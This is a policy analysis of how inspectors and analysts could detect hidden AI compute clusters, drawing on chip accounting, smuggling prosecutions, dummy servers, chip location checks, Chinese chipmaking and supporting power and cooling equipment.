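Subtracting the accelerators a state declared, exported or scrapped from those it acquired gives the number left unexplained. Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for uranium and call the difference "material unaccounted for".

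Suppose sellers' records show that a state received 1 million H100-equivalents, give or take 5 per cent. It re-exported 50,000, can prove that it scrapped 20,000, and shows inspectors 850,000. That leaves 80,000 unaccounted for, but the error is 50,000 either way, so the real figure could be anywhere from 30,000 to 130,000. An analyst could be fairly sure that something was missing, but not that it amounted to a cluster of 100,000. A missing cluster of 10,000 would be too small to distinguish from the error.

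A real case of this kind involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 when it inventoried the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than the example cluster in the previous section.

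The gap does not prove that Megaspeed sent the chips to China. Some could have been in storage, on their way to a site or in the hands of a lawful buyer. Epoch allows that none may have been diverted. But few companies have 50,000 accelerators unaccounted for, and the gap gives investigators a reason to ask where these specific machines are.

Delays alone can produce a large remainder. Sales in 2025 averaged about 1.1 million H100-equivalents a month. If every chip took one month to go from recorded sale to installation, about that many would be missing from data centers at any moment for innocent reasons. Epoch assumes that CoreWeave took about three months to put new chips to work in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year. Nvidia's sales figures also exclude chips it has made but not delivered. Its inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, or about 30 per cent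 of a recent quarter's sales.

Serial numbers would remove most of this uncertainty. An inspector with a list of every accelerator shipped to a country, identified by serial number, could ask to see particular machines instead of estimating a total. If a machine was in transit, its owner could show the shipping papers and, a month later, the machine itself. Outside researchers have no such list, but manufacturers should be able to compile one covering the first sale of each accelerator they make.

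Even a remainder of zero would not prove that a state has no hidden cluster. Smuggled accelerators never appear in its import records, so leaving them out of its declaration creates no gap. Rented chips create no gap either, because ownership figures assign them to the cloud company. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to use accelerators in foreign data centers over the internet. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total, including rented computing, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), more than double Epoch's figure for what Chinese customers officially own.

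### Chips bought before an agreement

If governments agreed to limit AI tomorrow, the world would already contain more than 20 million H100-equivalents that nobody had been required to report. A state that had bought some of them openly could hide a cluster by leaving it out of its first declaration, and there would be no suspicious purchase to find.

An agreement is therefore most vulnerable when inspectors first count the existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. In the first count described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, each state would report its chips, inspectors would visit and count them, and cameras would then show whether any left. The paper recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data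 centers, partly because many small sites could act together as one large one.

The best check on the opening declaration would be sales records from before the agreement. Sellers would need to keep them, and governments would need the right to compare them. The records would be most complete for first sales and much poorer for second-hand accelerators, which may have been resold several times among companies that have since closed.

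Chips from before an agreement would matter less if the industry kept growing. At the end of 2025, accelerators sold before 2025 supplied only about a third of the world's AI computing power. A hidden cluster could still do everything it did before, but lawful developers would be far ahead of it. If the agreement stopped or capped production, old chips would stay important for as long as they worked.

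Accelerators eventually fail, and replacing them creates new purchases. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in the accelerators or their memory interrupted training of its Llama 3 model about 200 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, the number of faults in a year would equal about 8 per cent of the number of chips. Fewer chips than that would need replacing, because some faults clear after a restart.

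If a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s lost 5 per cent of its chips a year, its operator would need 5,000 replacements, enough to fill 625 servers. Two or three such orders might reveal a cluster whose original purchase went unnoticed. But the operator could buy spares at the start, shut down the weakest machines, or have chips repaired in its own country. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in the Chinese city of Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia accelerators, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month. A warranty claim would reveal more than a repair, because the manufacturer could tell from the serial number that the chip was in the wrong country.

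A state can also claim that missing accelerators broke years ago and were scrapped. The claim is hard to refute because nobody agrees on how long the chips last. Epoch does not subtract retired chips from its totals. An agreement could require owners to keep failed accelerators until an inspector had recorded them.

### The American smuggling cases

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The prosecutions that followed concern unlicensed exports, not the supply of a hidden government cluster, but they are still the best evidence of how large numbers of accelerators go missing after a lawful first sale.

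The Justice Department calls one investigation Operation Gatekeeper. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. He faced up to ten years in prison. Covering Katy News, a local newspaper, reported that he had agreed to cooperate with the authorities.

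The Wire China reported in March 2026 that two other men had pleaded not guilty and would face a jury in Houston. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, had workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and that the export papers described the accelerators as generic computer parts. They also allege that Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese IT company, helped organize inspections of the relabeled goods and discussed giving false information to the authorities.

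The paperwork for these shipments misdescribed the goods, so export statistics would not have revealed them, and investigators had to look inside the boxes. According to CyberScoop, which obtained court documents, officials seized a misdeclared shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, and investigators later used an undercover agent at a warehouse.

Hao Global also received more than $50 million that originated in China, some of it from a logistics company in Hong Kong. The public broadcaster KEDT (2025) quoted the US attorney in Houston as calling Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets. A firm with no data center and no staff to run one has little lawful use for thousands of accelerators, so the order combined with these finances has a much higher likelihood ratio than the order alone.

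The $160 million includes goods that never reached China. At the server prices given earlier, that sum would buy between 4,600 and 6,700 accelerators. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 as delivered, based on the plea agreement. American authorities seized more than $50 million in accelerators and cash.

The December 2025 announcement came the same day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. Such a purchase had been strong evidence of smuggling, but it would soon be an ordinary transaction for a licensed buyer. Nvidia had not begun those shipments by the end of January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

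The Janford Realtor case is far smaller. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with using a company of that name to export Nvidia accelerators through Malaysia and Thailand. The company had a real estate agency's name but, according to the indictment, never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors say it sent 400 A100s, an older model, to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that the defendants received nearly $3.9 million from China. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, which included H100s and H200s. Epoch rates the 400 A100s as equivalent to only 126 H100s, so the case matters mainly because the company's purchases did not match its supposed business.

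The largest case involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the company, including an executive, with sending servers to China through a Southeast Asian buyer ("Company-1" in the indictment). They did not charge Supermicro itself. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors allege that about $510 million worth went to China in April and May 2025, and that most of what Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction eventually went there. When Epoch published its study in late April, no court had tested these claims.

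The strongest clue in the indictment is prosecutors' claim that Company-1 could not have stored or used the quantities it was buying. Any analyst could look for such a mismatch, and comparing the company's orders with its buildings and power supply might have revealed it before the servers left. The Commerce Department had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public. The hold suggests that officials were already suspicious, but it does not show what first made them so.

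Epoch estimates that $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 accelerators, with the computing power of 141,000 H100s. A single buyer may have moved enough hardware for a cluster larger than the example in the previous section. But prosecutors describe a network of brokers in China, and chips that pass through many brokers probably end up in many places.

| Case | Period of the exports | Amount | Legal status |
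|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper: Hsu and Hao Global | October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Guilty pleas in October 2025 |
| Gatekeeper: Gong and Yuan | Not specified by the Justice Department | Not stated separately | Not-guilty pleas, awaiting trial in March 2026 |
| Janford Realtor | October 2024 to January 2025 | 400 A100s; nearly $3.9 million received from China | Four people charged in November 2025 |
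| Supermicro | April and May 2025 for the exports specifically claimed | $2.5 billion bought, of which about $510 million specifically claimed as diverted | Three people charged in March 2026 |

Another federal case, in California in October 2026, involves about $300 million, which is nearly twice the Gatekeeper total but about an eighth of what Company-1 bought.

The smugglers used trading companies and false papers much as Khan's network did, but their task was easier. Khan's suppliers had to make parts to order, which left drawings, test certificates and a specification that an expert might recognize. A smuggled accelerator is a finished product, identical to thousands of others, that the manufacturer sold in good faith. It becomes suspicious only when it turns up in the wrong place, so investigators have to concentrate on the buyer's finances and facilities, and on what happens to the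 goods after delivery.

### End-use checks and dummy servers

According to the Supermicro indictment, the defendants prepared for end-use checks by filling a warehouse with non-working copies of the servers already sent to China. Without the copies, a visiting official would have found that the buyer, Company-1, did not have the servers.

Dummies can make an on-site check almost worthless as reassurance. Suppose that 95 per cent of honest buyers pass the check, but only 20 per cent of smugglers do so without dummies. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21. If an analyst initially put the chance that a buyer was a smuggler at 10 per cent, a successful check would lower it to about 2 per cent. If dummies let 80 per cent of smugglers pass, the likelihood ratio rises to 0.84, and a successful check lowers the chance only from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent.

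Fake servers could also delay detection if officials used earlier visits to decide where to look next, because a buyer that had passed an inspection would become a lower priority.

Better checks can restore much of the value that inspections lose to dummy servers. An inspector can pick machines at random, have the owner switch them on, and compare the serial numbers read electronically from the chips with the manufacturer's list. The inspector can also check that the site's electricity use matches the number of servers, since a hall of working H100 servers draws megawatts and a hall of dummies draws almost nothing. To pass these checks, a smuggler would need real accelerators and the power to run them, which would remove most of the benefit of smuggling. Even one dummy would be extremely strong evidence of smuggling, because an honest buyer has hardly any reason to own one.

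These checks need trained staff and time. The enforcement budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency responsible for chip exports, has shrunk in real terms while its duties have grown, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group (CNAS, 2025). Sellers make some visits themselves. Epoch quotes a press account of a Chinese broker, known only as William, whose $120 million order was so large that Nvidia required an inspection to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch still includes the order among those allegedly smuggled.

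### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch's tally of every public allegation comes to about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s, by the end of 2025. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power. Hao Global accounts for less than 1 per cent, despite the attention that Gatekeeper received. The total therefore depends heavily on one case in which prosecutors had yet to prove their claims and another in which nobody had shown where the missing chips went.

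Epoch estimates that smuggling, including undetected smuggling, totals 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's, excluding what Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch's estimate draws on both ends of the trade. At the export end, Epoch lowered the total from known cases to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected cases. Its central assumption was that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the diverted chips, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. The result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

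At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. Reporters had found dozens of distributors offering banned accelerators, often openly, since selling them is not a crime in China. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, extended the calculation to 2025, and arrived at about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

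The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch based it partly on other researchers' estimates that the authorities detect 25 to 33 per cent of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate. The same known cases would imply eight times as much smuggling at a detection rate of 10 per cent as at 80 per cent.

| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | 90 per cent range |
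|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges overlap, but they don't independently confirm each other. ChinaTalk projected its figure from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch modeled its calculation of the Chinese market on CNAS's work. An error in CNAS's guess about how much each seller handles could affect all three estimates.

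Even the low end of Epoch's range would be enough for almost three clusters of 100,000 H100s, so a state could probably acquire the hardware for one without the exporting country's permission. It is less clear whether the state could secretly gather the hardware in one place, because most of the reported deals were for hundreds or a few thousand chips. A buyer who wanted 100,000 would need many such deals, and any of the sellers might talk to a journalist. A single large diversion like the one alleged in the Supermicro case would involve fewer people but leave a much bigger gap in one company's accounts.

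### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A visit shows where an accelerator is only on the day of the visit. If a chip could prove its own location, the seller or an inspector could check it more often and without traveling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way to do this by measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside the chip, and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Its owner could delay the reply to make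 the chip seem farther away but could not make it seem closer. Replies to servers in several places narrow down the chip's location.

The private key is the weak point, because an owner who extracts it can have a computer in Singapore sign replies on behalf of an accelerator in Shenzhen. Today's chips may not be secure enough to stop a well-funded government from extracting a key. Such a government might still struggle to extract keys from 100,000 chips if each chip had its own key and the government had to open the chip's package to get it.

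A chip that stops responding may be in a hidden cluster with no outside connection, but it may also be broken, in storage, or on a closed network that its owner runs for security. Inspectors would have to visit or ask for an explanation, as they would for any other missing machine. But they would know within days which machines to ask about, while a physical inventory might take a year to reveal the gap.

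At the end of 2025, American rules did not require accelerators to report their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress that May, would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced chips, but it had not become law. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the government explore such features. In December Nvidia said it had developed software that customers could choose to install to estimate a chip's location from the timing of its replies.

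Optional software is of little use against smugglers, because they will not install it. A requirement would work better but would mostly cover new accelerators, unless owners fitted a second processor beside their existing ones. The millions of chips sold without such a feature would remain the easiest to hide, and inspectors would have to find them through sales records and visits.

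## What a state buys when it makes its own accelerators

Finished accelerators already contain their high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a separate order for HBM suggests that the buyer makes accelerators rather than just installing them in a data center. If a hidden cluster runs on smuggled Nvidia servers, its operator won't appear in the HBM makers' sales records.

HBM purchases are a good clue for finding a chip maker. HBM can't be plugged into an ordinary circuit board, because it connects to the processor through thousands of wires so fine that only an advanced packaging plant can place them. Accelerator makers buy most of the supply, and Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia alone takes 52 per cent of it in 2026. A bulk order from a trading company with no chip design and no packaging plant would be almost as hard to explain as an order for centrifuge rotors.

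But an HBM order doesn't show whether the program behind it is secret. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1 million to 2 million of Huawei's accelerators, before American export controls took effect in December 2024. The coming controls explain that stockpiling without any hidden cluster.

### Who supplies each step

An accelerator's designer sends the design to a contract chipmaker, or foundry, which builds the circuits on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. A lithography machine uses light to copy a pattern from a mask onto the wafer, and other machines etch away or deposit material. The finished wafer is cut into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A memory company stacks its own dies to make HBM. A packaging plant then mounts the logic dies and the HBM on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring.

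The industry names its manufacturing processes in nanometers, and a lower number means more transistors in the same area. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all of the most advanced logic dies. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, where no rival has similar scale or yield (the share of output that works).

ASML is the only seller of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. It also has 98.7 per cent of the market for immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to Low, Turner and Dean (2026) in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. These older machines focus light through water. A factory can use them to make 7-nanometer chips by exposing the same layer of the chip several times, though at a higher cost.

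| Step | Main suppliers | Chinese source | What an order suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC | SMIC; new Huawei plants | A chip whose design the foundry can examine |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT and XMC, in small quantities | The buyer makes accelerators |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Companies that Huawei has not named | The buyer makes accelerators or other high-end chips |
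| EUV machines | ASML | A prototype that had made no chips by late 2025 | A factory for the most advanced chips |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML | Aishengna, about five in 2026 | A factory for any of many kinds of chip |

### China's position in late 2026

China is the main case because it has a large chip industry and limited access to foreign accelerators. American controls now cover nearly every step in the table. The December 2024 rules restricted HBM and extended American jurisdiction to foreign-made chipmaking tools that contain any American integrated circuit. Exporters have to presume that all foreign-made chipmaking tools contain one, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.

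Since 19 November 2026, a further rule has required foundries and packaging companies to presume that logic chips made on a 16-nanometer process or below are controlled if they have enough transistors. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the companies need a license to transfer such chips unless the designer has approved or authorized status. TSMC responded by halting affected Chinese orders, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC's guidance generally limits those customers to 28- and 40-nanometer chips without HBM or advanced packaging. Even for orders placed through subsidiaries abroad, the company must also look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, details that an analyst looking for a front company would also want.

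China's largest accelerator maker is Huawei, which sells its chips under the name Ascend. Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of the computing power that Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in the same year. The estimate for 2026 is a sum of memory supplies:

| Accelerator | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
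|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory similar to that in phones | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Each Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, so a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 200,000 of them. That is about 11 per cent of Huawei's output for 2026, or six weeks' production. Worldwide, the same amount of computing power was less than three days of sales in 2025.

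The logic dies would be the easiest part to produce. Each Ascend 950 contains two dies of about 400 square millimeters, and a standard wafer fits roughly 143 such dies. If half of them work, the cluster's 400,000 dies would take about 5,600 wafers. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes the dies for Huawei. 3DTested quotes a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips will reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, so the cluster would use less than three days of that capacity. SMIC's other customers, including phone makers and rival accelerator designers such as Cambricon, would hardly notice.

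HBM would be far harder to divert. A cluster of 950DTs would use five-sixths of the Chinese-made HBM that Epoch expects Huawei to receive in 2026. But Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites a Korean report that CXMT was still testing HBM3, a generation the rest of the industry has moved beyond, and was unlikely to mass-produce it within the year. If that is right, Epoch's figure of 240,000 accelerators may be too high, and a hidden cluster would have to rely on smuggled memory. At the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch calls very conservative, enough memory for 200,000 of these accelerators would cost less than $300 million.

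The state could also do without HBM. The 950PR has the same computing die as the 950DT but uses memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. Its memory moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second instead of 4, so the chip is slower at work limited by memory bandwidth. A cluster of 200,000 chips would take a little over a quarter of Huawei's planned 950PR output, and an analyst who tracked only HBM would miss it.

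This bottleneck should ease. Epoch expects that by 2028 China will make enough HBM for Huawei to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents a year. A cluster of 100,000 would then take a tenth of a year's output.

### The TSMC dies in a Huawei accelerator

TSMC stopped shipping chips to Huawei in September 2020 to comply with American rules. Four years later, the Canadian research firm TechInsights bought a Huawei accelerator card, the Atlas 300T A2, and ground down its Ascend 910B processor to examine the silicon, as heise online's *Surprise* describes. TechInsights found that one of the dies came from TSMC. A laboratory can often identify a die's manufacturer, even if the package carries another company's name, because transistors and wiring differ in size and shape between foundries' processes.

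TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its findings, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department, according to The Japan Times (2024). TSMC also stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Reuters' sources said Sophgo had ordered chips matching the one in the accelerator, according to TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The United States later blacklisted Sophgo and considered fining TSMC $1 billion or more, according to Tweakers' *Reuters*.

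By then TSMC had shipped very large numbers of the dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million of them, The Decoder reports. Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, uses two dies, so the stock could supply about 1.45 million accelerators if every die worked. Epoch's figures imply that each 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100, so that would be enough for more than ten clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

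TSMC was much better placed to recognize the order than SCOPE, the Malaysian workshop that made centrifuge casings. A foundry receives the complete layout of the chip, including its size and the number of transistors, and TSMC had made Huawei's earlier chips. It may have recognized the order. Li writes in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* that TSMC alerted the American authorities after receiving a suspicious order that resembled the Huawei processor, but the Japan Times' source says the teardown prompted the alert. Either way, most of the dies had probably shipped before the warning.

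The teardown was possible because Huawei was selling the product. TechInsights (2025) later also obtained and analyzed a 910C, and Epoch reports that a teardown of that model found TSMC logic dies and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. If a state put all its diverted dies into a hidden cluster, no laboratory could buy one to take apart. Investigators would have to find the order in the foundry's files, and they would need a reason to search them.

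### The secret lithography project

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had completed a prototype extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen (Daily Sabah, *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power*, 2025). The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

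The project bought parts much as Khan's customers had. It took components from older ASML machines and found others on the second-hand market, sometimes through chains of intermediaries that hid the final buyer. It also used export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, according to two of Reuters' sources. Canon said it was unaware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. International banks regularly auction used chipmaking equipment, and older ASML machines were still being auctioned in China in October 2025.

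Most of these purchases would have looked ordinary, because Chinese factories run many older ASML machines and need spares for them. But ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so nobody there has one to repair. An order from a Chinese buyer for parts that fit only an EUV machine, such as its mirrors, would therefore stand out. The project had the most difficulty obtaining optics of this kind, like those that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

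Reuters learned of the machine from people who knew about the project, not from purchase records. The recruits worked under false names, but the wider effort left public traces. These didn't reveal the prototype, but they showed where to look for one. A team under Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and one of the institutes involved advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website.

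Later reports suggest that the machine is still far from useful. Low and colleagues note that ASML had early EUV tools in 2006 but that commercial production with them began only in 2019. They therefore take the late 2030s as a starting point for forecasting when Chinese EUV machines will be in large-scale use. In October 2026 the Shanghai company Langdao Silex was promoting a prototype EUV light source that it hoped to commercialize within three to five years. Jo (2026) writes in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that the prototype's reported performance fell far short of what a factory needs. The experts Jo interviewed suspected that such announcements were partly meant to attract funding and weaken support for export controls.

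China has moved faster with the older technology. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that the state-owned company Aishengna had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. Planned output is about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to the Straits Times article *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five with ASML's 130 a year. Aishengna's machines still need testing, and Low and colleagues' starting estimate is that Chinese immersion machines will make 7-nanometer chips commercially in the mid-2030s.

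Aishengna had no website and had disclosed nothing about its work. But its corporate records showed that it was founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital, had two state-owned shareholders, and shared an address with a lithography startup. An analyst could have found these records and suspected a lithography project without seeing any purchases, but could not have told from them how far the project had got.

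### Iran's move to home production

After buying from the Khan network, Iran set up its own workshops to make centrifuge components. It no longer had to order finished rotors abroad. It still had to order the materials and machine tools to make them, but those have many more lawful buyers.

Iran kept buying revealing parts even after it began making its own centrifuges. David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security reported in 2013 that an Iranian buyer had tried to order 100,000 ring magnets from a Chinese company. That would have been enough for about 50,000 P1 centrifuges, at two magnets each. Iran apparently still preferred to buy the magnets rather than make them.

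The 2015 nuclear agreement dealt with the change by extending inspection to the workshops. Iran had to declare its rotor tubes and bellows and the flow-forming and fiber-winding machines used to make them, and the IAEA monitored both. Iran began restricting this access in 2021 and had the IAEA's cameras removed in 2022. The agency then lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, and foreign sales records could not supply the missing figures.

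A state that starts making its own accelerators also moves its purchases further up the supply chain. Iran could buy metal and machine tools from many suppliers, whereas a chip factory still depends on ASML or on a handful of unproven domestic machines. The seller can therefore track a chip maker's purchases more easily than Iran's, but they are no easier to interpret because a large open industry buys the same equipment.

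### Could a covert factory make the chips?

For the newest accelerators, the evidence strongly supports Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that a covert factory is not feasible today. An ASML EUV machine weighs 180 tons and has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers. China cannot yet make chips of that class even in its known factories.

The claim is weaker for a cluster of older or slower chips. The 5,600 wafers in the earlier example, spread over a year, come to fewer than 500 a month. Suppose each wafer must pass through an immersion machine 60 times, and the machine exposes 200 wafers an hour but runs only half the time. It would make about 72,000 exposures a month, and the plant would need only 28,000, so a single machine could handle them all.

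Such a plant would still need at least one of every other tool, a clean room, very pure water and chemicals, and engineers who had made these chips before. Lack of experience may be the greatest obstacle. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, compared with about three at TSMC for similar chips. A new factory that could not openly hire staff or call in its suppliers would probably do worse than SMIC, and a lower yield would mean it needed more wafers and machines. It would also need a source of packaging and memory.

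Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right that covert factories are not yet feasible, but the lack of experience is a better reason than the size of the building. The Shenzhen laboratory shows that a state can keep a factory-sized project out of the press for at least several months. They expect covert factories to become feasible as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, but they think hidden clusters will become impossible to find before then.

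A state with an open chip industry has little reason to build a secret factory, because it can divert dies from a known factory, where the machines, staff and purchases all have a lawful explanation.

### Telling secret output from open output

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to Low and colleagues, and Chinese customers accounted for roughly 16 per cent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. Some imports go to foreign-owned factories. According to The Tech Portal's *TSMC secures annual US licence to import chipmaking equipment for China operations* (2026), TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all have annual American licenses to bring equipment into their Chinese plants. The same machines make chips for cars, phones and household goods. So one more order is weak evidence of anything secret, and it would be easy to overlook one missing machine among 180.

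ASML's service records are more useful than its sales records. Its machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so the company has a good idea of which ones are running and where. This would help expose a machine moved to an undeclared plant. ASML's records don't cover machines that Aishengna builds and services within China. Foreign records will also cover less of the industry if China enforces a reported rule that new or expanded factories buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers.

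Tool purchases can also show how many wafers a factory can process. To work out how many accelerators those wafers yield, an inspector also needs to know the share of dies that work, which the factory could misstate. Huawei's expected output of about 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take around 30,000 wafers if half the dies worked. If the factory claimed that only 40 per cent worked, it could report more than 400,000 good dies as scrap. Those dies would make over 200,000 accelerators, enough for the whole hidden cluster. The number of machines and wafers would still match the declaration.

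Inspectors could catch this by counting dies at the factory and keeping the rejects until someone had tested a sample. They could count again at the packaging plants, where every die has to go before it can be used. For accelerators that use HBM, they could compare the number of stacks delivered with the number of accelerators declared. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each chip from fabrication through packaging to installation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining tracking of new chips with export controls on the goods needed to make them.

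Outside analysts have none of these counts today. Epoch bases its estimate of Huawei's output on reported shipments and assumptions about memory supply. At the extremes of its confidence intervals, Huawei's output rises from under 4 per cent of Nvidia's to 6 per cent. If Nvidia's output is as expected, the difference is roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, so several hidden clusters could fit within the error.

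## What transformers, cooling and network equipment reveal

If a state smuggles accelerators or makes its own, foreign sales records may miss them, but the state still has to power the chips, cool them and connect them to one another. Of this supporting equipment, fast network switches and liquid cooling are the best evidence that a site is for AI, although supercomputers also need both. Transformers, switchgear, generators and chillers show little more than that someone is building a large electrical load.

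An order for transformers, cooling or network equipment becomes suspicious when it doesn't fit what the buyer says it is building, as when a supposed cryptocurrency mine orders thousands of fast switches. The equipment alone doesn't show that a site is secret. The most revealing orders also tend to come last, because developers reserve transformers years ahead but don't need switches until the servers arrive.

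### Transformers and switchgear

Power lines carry electricity at high voltage to waste less of it. At the site's substation, a large power transformer lowers the voltage, and smaller transformers lower it again before it reaches the servers. Switchgear consists of the circuit breakers and switches that connect each circuit and cut the current after a fault. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and South Korea's HD Hyundai Electric are among the main makers of large transformers. ABB, Schneider Electric, Siemens and Eaton make switchgear.

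Utilities are the main buyers of large transformers, but factories, mines and railways buy them too, and hospitals buy smaller ones. *Not just Nvidia* (Jim, 2026) reported that data centers accounted for 6.3 per cent of new orders in HD Hyundai Electric's power business in 2026, and that the company expected 16 per cent in 2027. A later version of the article in the Cyprus Mail (2026) omits both shares, so they are uncertain. In India, data centers made up a fifth of ABB's outstanding orders in September 2026, according to Mint's *Power equipment makers struggle to keep pace with India’s data centre boom*. If these figures are typical, at least four-fifths of orders by value come from other customers, and many of the data centers don't do AI.

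A transformer's specification rules out some other buyers. An aluminum smelter needs rectifier transformers, which help turn mains current into a very large direct current, and a steelworks needs furnace transformers that can withstand sudden surges. But a data center uses the same general type as a utility. In many places the utility owns the substation and orders the transformer itself, so the order may not name the cluster's operator.

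Customs data are even less informative, because one international code covers every liquid-filled transformer above 10 megavolt-amperes, from those for mid-sized factories to those for nuclear power stations. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* notes that the codes for cables and conductors also group related products together, and recommends more detailed trade data on transformers and turbines.

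Buyers of large transformers wait years for them. A survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie from the second quarter of 2025 found an average wait of 128 weeks, and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) reports that analysts at the consultancy PwC put the longest waits at four years.

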